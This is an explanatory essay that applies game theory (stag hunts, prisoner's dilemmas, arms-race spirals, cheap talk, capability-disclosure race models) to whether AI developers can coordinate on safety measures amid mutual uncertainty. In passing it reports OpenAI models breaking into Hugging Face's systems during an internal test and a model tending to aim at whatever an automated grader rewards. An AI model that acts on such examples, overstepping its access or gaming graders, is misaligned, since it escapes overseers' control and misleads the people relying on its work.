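# Coordination among AI developers under partial information about each other's intentions

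## What AI developers know about one another

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete for the same customers, and the heads of several of them say the technology could do great harm. A safety measure takes time or money, or makes a model less useful, so a developer that adopts one alone may fall behind the others. Coordination means several developers adopt the measure together. They have to do this with partial information, because each knows its own aims and capabilities but is uncertain about the others'.

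Remarks by two AI company heads at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026 illustrate the difficulty of coordinating a slowdown. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up. He said "I think so", according to Robert Wright's newsletter account, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. On a separate panel, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he wished AI would take five to ten years to match people at nearly everything, though he thought it might take one or two. The moderator pointed out that he could slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that both sides would find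 it difficult to reach an "enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes that remark to introduce a model of two competing companies, as though "they" were rival companies. In the transcript that the World Economic Forum published, "they" are foreign adversaries, most prominently China. Amodei was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them. He may be right, but an agreement between Anthropic and Google would also require each company to find out whether the other was keeping it, and each has only a limited view of what the other is doing.

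### The developers and the measures

In late 2026 the main American developers are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI. The main Chinese ones include Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The size of the gaps between them depends on the measure used. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports rankings for the week of 16 to 22 November from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Google held the top three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, 39 points behind the leader. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. On another index, by the company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's newest model led at the most expensive setting and tied with its rivals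 at a lower one, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The measures that these companies might coordinate place very different burdens on them, and telling others about incidents is probably the lightest. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promised early warnings and some independent testing in a declaration called the Paris call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. Testing before release delays a finished model by some weeks. In July, Hassabis proposed that developers share each new model with an American standards body 30 days before launch and coordinate a slowdown if major risks come to light, according to Semafor. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning such a body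 themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate their own trade.

Safeguards are the filters and trained refusals that keep a model from helping with, for instance, a cyberattack. They make the model less useful because they also block legitimate requests. Anthropic advertised its Claude Fable 5.2 partly on the claim that it blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than the previous model (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Security means keeping thieves away from a model and keeping the model out of other people's computers. In September 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). In December the six companies agreed to announce by the end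 of the year how they would introduce internal controls against models that get into technical systems "in unexpected ways" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists them from easiest to hardest as a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on models that build improved versions of themselves, and a limit on the overall rate of development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that pacing does not mean stopping. He said progress would stay rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and similar work have significant costs.

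### What a rival can see and what it cannot

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, or read the safety framework in which a developer states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Job advertisements and building sites are also visible. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, an issue of the weekly newsletter Transformer, shows how much can become public within days. Anthropic's job listings suggested that it wanted people in speech, biology, cybersecurity and vision. An xAI engineer announced his departure days after saying on a podcast that the company used temporary carnival permits to speed up its Memphis data centre. Meta's chief technology officer said that a new team had delivered its first models internally and that they were "looking really good".

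That last example also shows the limits of what developers know about one another. A rival learned that Meta had an internal model, meaning one used inside the company but not released, and one adjective describing it. Developers sometimes learn about a rival's model by accident. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported one such disclosure by OpenAI. While explaining how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test, OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. Research methods have also become harder to see. In January, Hassabis described a pullback in open research in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

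Developers' motives are even harder to establish. The same issue of Transformer covered an argument over the private diary of Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI. Musk posted an extract in which Brockman asked himself what would take him "to $1B", and called it evidence of a conspiracy to commit fraud. Brockman replied that the lines concerned whether to accept Musk's own terms for the company. Press releases are unlikely to settle questions of motive that a private diary leaves in dispute. Personal acquaintance helps a little. Hassabis said in January that he was on good terms with nearly all the heads of the other leading developers, according to a summary of his Bloomberg interview, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). But a rival who knows a chief executive learns less about what the board would do if a competitor pulled ahead just before a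 stock-market listing, which the chief executive may not know either.

Deployers, the organisations that run or sell services on a model, find out how it behaves in daily work, as do their customers. In November 2026, Thezvi complained of mission creep in GPT-6.2 Astra and of its tendency to aim at whatever an automated grader would reward, while OpenAI's own charts showed the model about level with the best. A deployer can also be a rival developer. Google, like Amazon and Microsoft, offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its cloud. Some deployers can learn more than others, because Anthropic supplies Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. A deployer that buys access does not thereby learn how the developer trained the model or what it is training now.

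### Careful or racing: two payoff tables

In game theory, a player's type is the set of private facts that determine its preferences. For a developer, these would include how badly it wants to lead, how likely it thinks a disaster is, and how much delay its investors will tolerate. Rivals cannot observe a developer's type, so they form beliefs about it by assigning a probability to each possible type, and they revise these probabilities as evidence comes in.

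Suppose two developers each choose either to race or to be careful, which here means adopting some costly measure. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and danger. They are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The first number in each cell is for the developer choosing the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
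| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that a developer gives to its rival's being careful. Caution brings 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4p. Racing brings 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise:

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the probability a developer assigns to its rival being cautious, caution does at least as well as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p ≥ 2/3. A developer with no idea what its rival will do sets p at 1/2, which gives an expected payoff of 2 from caution and 2.5 from racing. It therefore races, even though it would most prefer that both be cautious.

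This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. If both developers are careful, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both race, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The threshold of 2/3 depends on the payoffs, especially the 0 that a careful developer gets when its rival races. If that payoff were 1, the threshold would drop to 1/2, and at 1.5 it would be 1/3. Other things being equal, developers therefore need much less trust to share warnings about incidents than to slow down, because a developer that shares warnings loses less if its rival doesn't reciprocate.

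Now let racing against a careful rival bring 5 where it brought 3.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a developer believes its rival will be cautious with probability p. Caution earns 4 if the rival is cautious and 0 if the rival races, so its expected payoff is 4p. Racing earns 5 or 2 in the same cases, so its expected payoff is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing is therefore better by 2 − p, which is at least 1 because p cannot exceed 1. Both developers race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a developer certain of its rival's caution would still race. A penalty of 2 for racing against a cautious rival would solve it by reducing that payoff from 5 to 3, below the 4 from mutual caution. An enforceable agreement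 would have roughly this effect.

Which of these games a developer is in depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company compares the rate at which further development raises its profits with the rate at which it risks a disaster that would end all companies' profits. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the gain is 1% and the risk is 3%, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. In the model, both companies know the risk. Real developers disagree about it, so two developers with the same commercial interests could be in different games without knowing it.

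The Davos remarks do not show which game the developers are playing. Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh took the same remarks to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did, which is the assurance game. Hassabis's "I think so" fits both, because in both games a player prefers the payoff of 4 when everyone pauses to the payoff of 2 when nobody does, and so would advocate a pause that held everyone. The games differ in whether he would keep to a pause if he were sure that the others were keeping to it and would not notice him breaking it. Chang did not ask him that, and an answer would have been cheap talk anyway, meaning a statement that does not directly affect payoffs and binds nobody.

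A rival therefore has to guess which type of developer it faces, and that guess directly affects p. A developer with a payoff of 5 in its table races whatever its rival does. So if a developer in the assurance game thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that its rival is of that type, p falls below 2/3 and it races too.

Even correct beliefs about types may not be enough to prevent a race. If Anthropic and Google are both in the assurance game and each knows this about the other, Anthropic may still doubt whether Google knows it about Anthropic. If Anthropic sees an even chance that Google expects Anthropic to race and would therefore race too, then Anthropic's p is at most one half, and Anthropic races even though it knows that Google is well disposed. Removing the doubt at every level requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it,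 and so on without end.

Developers can learn some of one another's intentions from public statements. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers signed a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing down, Fortune (2026) reported. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed mainly because it would build shared awareness that coordination is needed, according to The Decoder. On 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). From then on, it was common knowledge that they had said so, but not whether they meant it. In a headline in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Homeland Security News Wire asked whether the calls were a safety pause or "a strategic retreat".

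Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities differs from uncertainty about its intentions. The strength of the rival's hidden models and how fast they improve affect what either side would gain by racing, and therefore the numbers in the table. What the rival would choose to do with those models affects p. Measurement can resolve much of the uncertainty about capabilities. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal training curves and urged developers to pace themselves using a common measure of how well a model predicts text, according to the Arabic-language outlet Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). If the others followed, each could better judge how far along its rivals were, but not whether a rival that found itself ahead would hold back. Their only evidence of that is the rival's past conduct, which can mislead them because a developer that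 plans to exploit the others' restraint has good reason to behave well until it does so.

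## How doubt about intentions leads to racing

A developer that fears its rivals may take steps to protect itself, and the rivals may read those steps as an attempt to win. Political scientists call this the security dilemma and first described it in relations between states. Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, so a country that arms out of fear makes its neighbours afraid too. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis based his formal account on the stag hunt, with arming in place of racing.

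Data centres create a similar ambiguity among AI developers. A developer might build a very large data centre to study the dangers of a strong model before a less careful rival releases one, but from outside it would look the same as a data centre built to take the lead.

According to Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Jervis thought such spirals came partly from irrationality. If both sides knew they were in a stag hunt, sensible leaders could presumably agree not to build the weapons. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) offered an explanation that does not require irrationality. In his model, some states are greedy and want war, others want only security, and none can tell which type it is facing. The game runs over several periods, so a state's early arming gives the other side evidence about its type.

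A calculation with invented numbers shows how that evidence can mislead. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1/4 chance that its rival is greedy, meaning that it would race whatever anyone else did. In the assurance game of the previous section, the developer needs to be 2/3 sure that its rival is careful before being careful itself. It is 3/4 sure, so it holds back. Now the rival starts building a huge data centre. A greedy rival would certainly do so, and a security-seeking one would do so half the time, out of fear. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is greedy rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. The developer is now only 60% sure of a careful rival, which is below the 2/3 it needs, so it races even though the rival probably acted out of fear.

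Kydd's model has just two types of player, greedy players and security seekers. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if greedy players are rare enough in that model, security seekers have no reason to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, security seekers can have reason to arm even when greedy players are rare.

### How a few determined racers can make everyone race

Baliga and Sjöström wrote about two countries deciding at the same moment whether to buy weapons. The same model, put in terms of developers, has three quantities. Racing costs a developer c, which is its private type and could include money, staff time or its leaders' dislike of the risk. Racing against a careful rival brings a gain of m. Being careful against a rival that races brings a loss of d, which is larger than m. The payoffs for the developer choosing the row are:

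| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0 | −d |
| **Race** | m − c | −c |

Let q be the probability that the rival races. Caution then has an expected payoff of −qd and racing has one of (1 − q)m − c, so a developer races when

c ≤ m + q(d − m)

Setting c = 2, m = 1 and d = 4 gives the assurance game of the previous section, with 4 subtracted from every payoff. Under the rule, a developer then races when q is at least 1/3. This is the same threshold as before, expressed as the probability that the rival races instead of the probability that it is careful. Raising m to 3 gives the prisoner's dilemma. In general, a developer whose c is below m races even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

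Suppose that m is 0.05, d is 1, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each developer knows its own c but only this distribution for its rival's. A developer with a cost below 0.05 races whatever its rival does, so every other developer faces at least a 5% chance of a racing rival. Under the rule, at q = 0.05, developers with costs up to 0.0975 race as well. That raises q to 9.75%, which leads developers with costs up to about 0.143 to race. By the fourteenth step more than half of the possible types are racing, and the process does not settle until all of them are. These steps occur in the two developers' reasoning about each other, so they require no time to pass and nothing to be built. The process leads every type to race, even though 95% of them would have preferred that both developers be careful.

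The loss d makes a great difference. If s is the share of types that race, then in equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its choice alone, s = 0.05 + s(d − 0.05). This rearranges to

s = 0.05 / (1.05 − d)

At d = 0.5 about 9% race, at 0.8 a fifth, at 0.9 a third, and at 1 everyone.

These examples depart slightly from Baliga and Sjöström's model, which assumes that d is larger than every possible c, so that every type would race against a rival certain to race. When costs run up to 1 and d is 0.9, a tenth of types would stay careful even against such a rival, which is enough to stop the spiral with a third of types racing. Under the paper's assumption there are no such types, and if costs are evenly spread, everyone races for any m above zero, however small.

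It is hard to say whether any AI developer would rather lose than race. A developer might if its leaders believed that racing was likely to end in catastrophe. But they might also reason that a racing rival had already created the danger and that their own racing would add little to it. The model cannot represent this reasoning because c is the same whatever the rival does, which Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge is a real restriction.

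The spiral also requires enough types with costs just above those of the determined racers. The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the share of types with costs of c or less. An even spread of costs satisfies it. If low costs are instead rare, with F(c) = c², d = 1.1 and m still 0.05, only 0.25% of types race unconditionally, and there is an equilibrium in which about 0.3% race. Everyone racing is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. So for a developer deciding whether to hold back, the number of determined racers matters less than the number of rivals who are nearly indifferent.

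The paper's most encouraging result is that the spiral cannot start if even one side's preferences are common knowledge. With costs spread evenly, m at 0.05 and d at 1.1, suppose everybody knows that one developer's cost is above about 0.10. That developer has reason to be careful, because only 5% of possible rivals would race regardless of what it does. The rival knows this, expects caution, and is careful too unless it belongs to that 5%. One developer's openness can therefore protect both, but it is difficult to make a private cost common knowledge, since a chief executive's word would not be enough.

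### What talk can achieve

Every developer gains when its rival holds back, even a developer that intends to race, so all of them have a reason to say they will be cautious. If they all say this, nobody can tell from their statements which ones intend to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which cheap talk works.

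The equilibrium depends on a narrow band of "fairly tough" types, whose costs are in the middle of the range. They want to do whatever the rival does, and above all they want to know what that will be. "Very tough" types, with lower costs, mainly want the rival to be careful so that they can race against it. "Normal" types, with higher costs, also want the rival to be careful, but they intend to be careful themselves. In the equilibrium, fairly tough types say "hawk" and everyone else says "dove". If both sides say "hawk", each has revealed that it is willing to match caution with caution, and both are careful. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both race. If both say "dove", normal types are careful and very tough types race.

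A fairly tough developer that says "hawk" ends up in more races, but it never has to guess what the other will do. Its honesty also helps the others, because the group that says "dove" no longer includes the fairly tough. That leaves a gap in the range of costs between the very tough and the normal types, so fear cannot spread from one to the other. Normal types can then trust another developer that says "dove", as long as very tough ones are rare.

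Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of a race falls towards zero as m does. Solving their equations with evenly spread costs, d at 1.1 and m at only 0.001 gives about 8.6% very tough types, 1.1% fairly tough types and the rest normal. Every pair would race without talk, but with it both developers are careful in about 82% of pairs. In about another 15%, a very tough developer says "dove" and then races against a careful rival. Normal types accept that risk because the alternative is a certain race. This equilibrium is not guaranteed, because there is always another in which everyone ignores the messages.

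Baliga and Sjöström compare their types to episodes in diplomatic history. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, in which Britain would build no battleships if Germany built none. Germany took a hawkish line and the race went on. In 1935 Germany agreed by treaty to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to comply. British leaders had known that his strength was hard to judge and thought the chance worth taking. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have been an agreement between two sincere doves.

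In Trager's (2010) model of bargaining between states, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can arm, find new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. With these extra options, diplomatic statements can change what each side believes about the other's intentions, even when making them carries no direct penalty.

In September 2026, all four of the biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace. How much they learned about each other's intentions depends on whether a moderately competitive developer would have openly refused that day. They learned something if it would have, but almost nothing if the public mood made refusal impossible. In either case, a developer determined to exploit the others would have endorsed the slower pace, just as the very tough types say "dove".

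### Confirmations and common knowledge

Messages can also fail when nobody is greedy or lying. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, described two players who must coordinate when only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Suppose two AI developers usually face no serious danger and do best to carry on, but occasionally developer A discovers a danger that makes a joint pause best for both. The loss from pausing alone is then larger than the gain from pausing together, and pausing when there is no danger only brings a loss.

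When A finds the danger, its computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has, say, a 1% chance of getting lost. Each developer can see how many messages its own computer sent.

If A finds no danger, it carries on. If B hears nothing, the most likely reason is that there is no danger, so B carries on too. Suppose A finds a danger, sends one message and receives no reply. Either the message was lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The first explanation is slightly more likely, at about 50.3%, and if it is right, B heard nothing and is carrying on. A would lose more by pausing alone than it would gain from a joint pause, so it carries on even though it knows about the danger.

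B can now reason in the same way. If B received A's message, confirmed it and heard nothing more, its confirmation probably never arrived, in which case A is carrying on. The same argument applies at every step. After a thousand confirmations, both developers know about the danger and each knows that the other knows, up to a great many levels, but one of them has had no reply to its last message, so neither pauses.

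Few people would behave like this after a thousand confirmations, and Rubinstein himself presented the example as a paradox. Its practical lesson is that coordination depends on how the news reaches the players. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003) changes the set-up so that a mediator informs both players on equal terms, and coordination becomes possible as long as messages rarely fail. If the mediator sends each developer a separate message with a 1% chance of loss, a developer that receives its message can be 99% sure that the other did too, without any chain of confirmations.

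This favours a single body that alerts every developer at once over a series of private calls between developers or meetings that leave someone out. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players and shows that coordination can also fail when they meet publicly in groups but never all together.

### What people do in experiments

People in laboratory experiments do not follow chains of reasoning to the end, but groups of them still fail to reach the outcome they all prefer. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), people in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but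 a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

The experimenters announced the lowest number after every round, and the group's choices quickly fell to 1. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and most settled on 7. In later experiments with groups of three and six, the smaller groups also coordinated more easily.

All the players knew the payoffs, and nobody could profit from another's caution by choosing a low number, so players had no reason to fear that others were greedy. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to strategic uncertainty (doubt about what the others will do) and noted that the usual theoretical rules for choosing between equilibria do not explain the pattern. Doubt about motives makes coordination harder, but removing that doubt would not be enough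 to secure coordination in a large group.

If a developer in the assurance game faces five rivals instead of one, and a single racer is enough to inflict the full loss on careful developers, the 2/3 threshold applies to the chance that all five rivals are careful. If their choices are independent, each must then be careful with a probability of about 92%. An agreement among six developers therefore requires far more confidence in each member than an agreement between two, unless the agreement still works when one member defects.

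In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested cheap talk with pairs of players. In one game, a safe action paid a fixed amount and a riskier action paid more, but only if the partner also chose it. Pairs almost never reached the better outcome without messages. Roughly half reached it when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and about nine in ten did when both could. Hearing the partner's intention seems to have mattered as much as stating one's own. In another type of game, which included an extra cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures, so no form of communication was best in every game.

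The nine-in-ten result probably overstates how much talk could help AI developers coordinate. In that experiment, a player who chose the safe action earned the same whatever the partner did, and so gained nothing by misleading the partner. A developer that races is better off if its rival is careful, so it is tempted to mislead the rival, which was Aumann's worry. The players also had no investors and only an afternoon's pay at stake.

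### Which game AI developers are in

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, model the race and give an exact condition that separates the two games. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country develops AGI first and gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c from the added danger, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's c is a private cost of racing.

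Suppose that A is 10, B is 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline has a 1/4 chance of coming first against one that accelerates. If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance and expects 6. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 3/4 and it expects 8, minus c. Accelerating therefore gains 2 at a cost of c. When c is 1, each side accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, neither wants to accelerate alone, and the game is an assurance game. In general, with x as the slower side's chance of coming first, it is a prisoner's dilemma when

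(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Despite the title, then, the model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games. Once one side accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so the other may as well accelerate too and improve its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. They also conclude that the game would become an assurance game if both countries recognised a larger danger. Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled companies, thought the executives' remarks at Davos suggested an assurance game.

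The RAND result needs care when applied to companies, because it assumes that both players know all the payoffs and agree about the danger, and that each country directs its companies. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so they may count only part of the harm from a catastrophe in c. That pushes companies towards the prisoner's dilemma. On the other hand, if rivals can copy a new model within months, being first is worth little more than being second, and A − B is small. The leading models are close together in current rankings, which suggests that this is so. But the rankings can't settle the matter, because the argument for racing is that AGI would give its first developer a lead that nobody could close.

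Abraham and colleagues also looked at a longer game in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the players earn money from less advanced systems in the meantime. If c is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, two players who commit to a pace from the start can sustain mutual caution when being careful earns at least 0.11 more per round than racing against a careful rival. Caution might earn more if customers paid extra for reliable models or left a developer after an accident. If faster developers sell more, the interim earnings make mutual caution harder to sustain. Sales figures from before and after serious incidents would provide some evidence about which is true.

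Racing is poor evidence about developers' intentions, because mistrustful players in an assurance game race just as players in a prisoner's dilemma do. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, everyone races even when a player is very unlikely to have prisoner's dilemma preferences. A developer's behavior when it is confident that its rivals are being careful would be better evidence. Board papers would be particularly useful if they showed a developer deciding whether to keep an expensive safeguard after learning that its rivals had adopted the same one, in a situation where others could not observe its choice.

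The timing of public decisions offers weaker evidence. If developers tend to adopt a safeguard soon after their rivals do, that suggests an assurance game, since in a prisoner's dilemma a rival's caution gives a developer no reason to follow. But they might all be reacting to the same frightening incident or expected law. A better test would be whether rivals follow when one developer adopts a safeguard for a reason that applies only to it, such as a court settlement.

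## Whether knowing who is ahead makes a race safer

Two developers can end up in a race that neither wants because they doubt each other's intentions. Learning each other's capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. If other developers published their internal training curves, as OpenAI's chief scientist did in November 2026, a developer that found it was a year ahead could spend longer on testing, but one that found it was two weeks ahead might skip some tests.

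### When the smallest lead wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

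A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a weak team can win by skipping precautions when µ is small.

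Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. A small cut in precautions, δ, raises a team's chance of winning by δ/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s, where s is the team's level of precautions. The cut also lowers the team's payoff by δ in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e). If that number is above 1, the team takes complete precautions.

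If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. Weak teams take more risk because they will probably lose otherwise.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can catch up by choosing s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 1 allows complete safety, but a leader that is barely ahead of its rival takes hardly any precautions.

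The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Capabilities unknown | Each knows its own | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 1, µ = 10** | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Publicity is especially harmful in the second row, where ability matters most. When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too, the chance of which falls as 1/µ². When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks if they are closely matched, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/µ. Publicity helps in the third row because lower enmity makes a lead of 0.5 enough for complete safety, whereas a team that knows only its own capability always takes some risk at these values.

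Ignorance is the safest condition in all three rows, but developers can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so in practice they can only choose whether to keep their capabilities private or make them public. The number of teams also matters. With the first row's values but five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 60% when capabilities are unknown and about 67% when they are either private or public.

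### When luck also matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. They wrote about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with the same capabilities, precautions and enmity, but they gave the state with the lower score some chance of winning. If k is a state's score, x − s, then

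Pr(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead in score affects who wins. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

With public capabilities and enmity at 0.9, solving the model's equations gives these chances of disaster:

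| Gap in capability | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 26% | 78% |
| **0.5** | 17% | 53% |
| **1** | 9% | 9% |

Each column shows why information about capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because neither expects the laggard to catch up. Rivals who learn that they are level cut their precautions to get ahead. The harm from a tie depends on m. Two level rivals each choose a safety of 2/(m × e), so at this enmity they take complete precautions if m is below about 2.2.

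Which effect is larger overall depends on how often each gap occurs and on what the states would have done without the information. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public and private capabilities with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. They found that private capabilities are more dangerous below a decisiveness of about 6, and public ones above it. When luck plays a larger part, evenly matched rivals quickly lose their reason to cut corners, because a slightly higher score no longer makes winning much more likely. A state that knows only that it is weak responds more slowly, because it still expects to be behind.

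Above 6, openness does not raise the chance of disaster very much at these values. If even the smallest lead always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a chance of just under 50% whether capabilities are private or public. Anyone who uses this model to argue for secrecy therefore has to show that ability matters much more than it does at these values, as in the row with µ at 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. In their simulations, the danger rose steadily as the loser's share of the responsibility grew. This version is closer to the situation of AI developers, because a developer that comes second still trains and runs powerful models.

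It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when a field is new and nobody knows what will work, and high when the remaining steps are well understood. Developers that can predict a model's performance from its training curve are presumably closer to the second case. But both m and the enmity are lower if rivals can quickly copy each new model. A developer that expects AI systems to build their own successors soon would probably put both m and the enmity higher than one that expects years of gradual improvement, even if the two knew the same things about who was ahead.

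### What happened when rivals found out

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States began building its own quickly. In 1961, when the United States had 40 such missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had shared its true capabilities in a way the Americans could believe.

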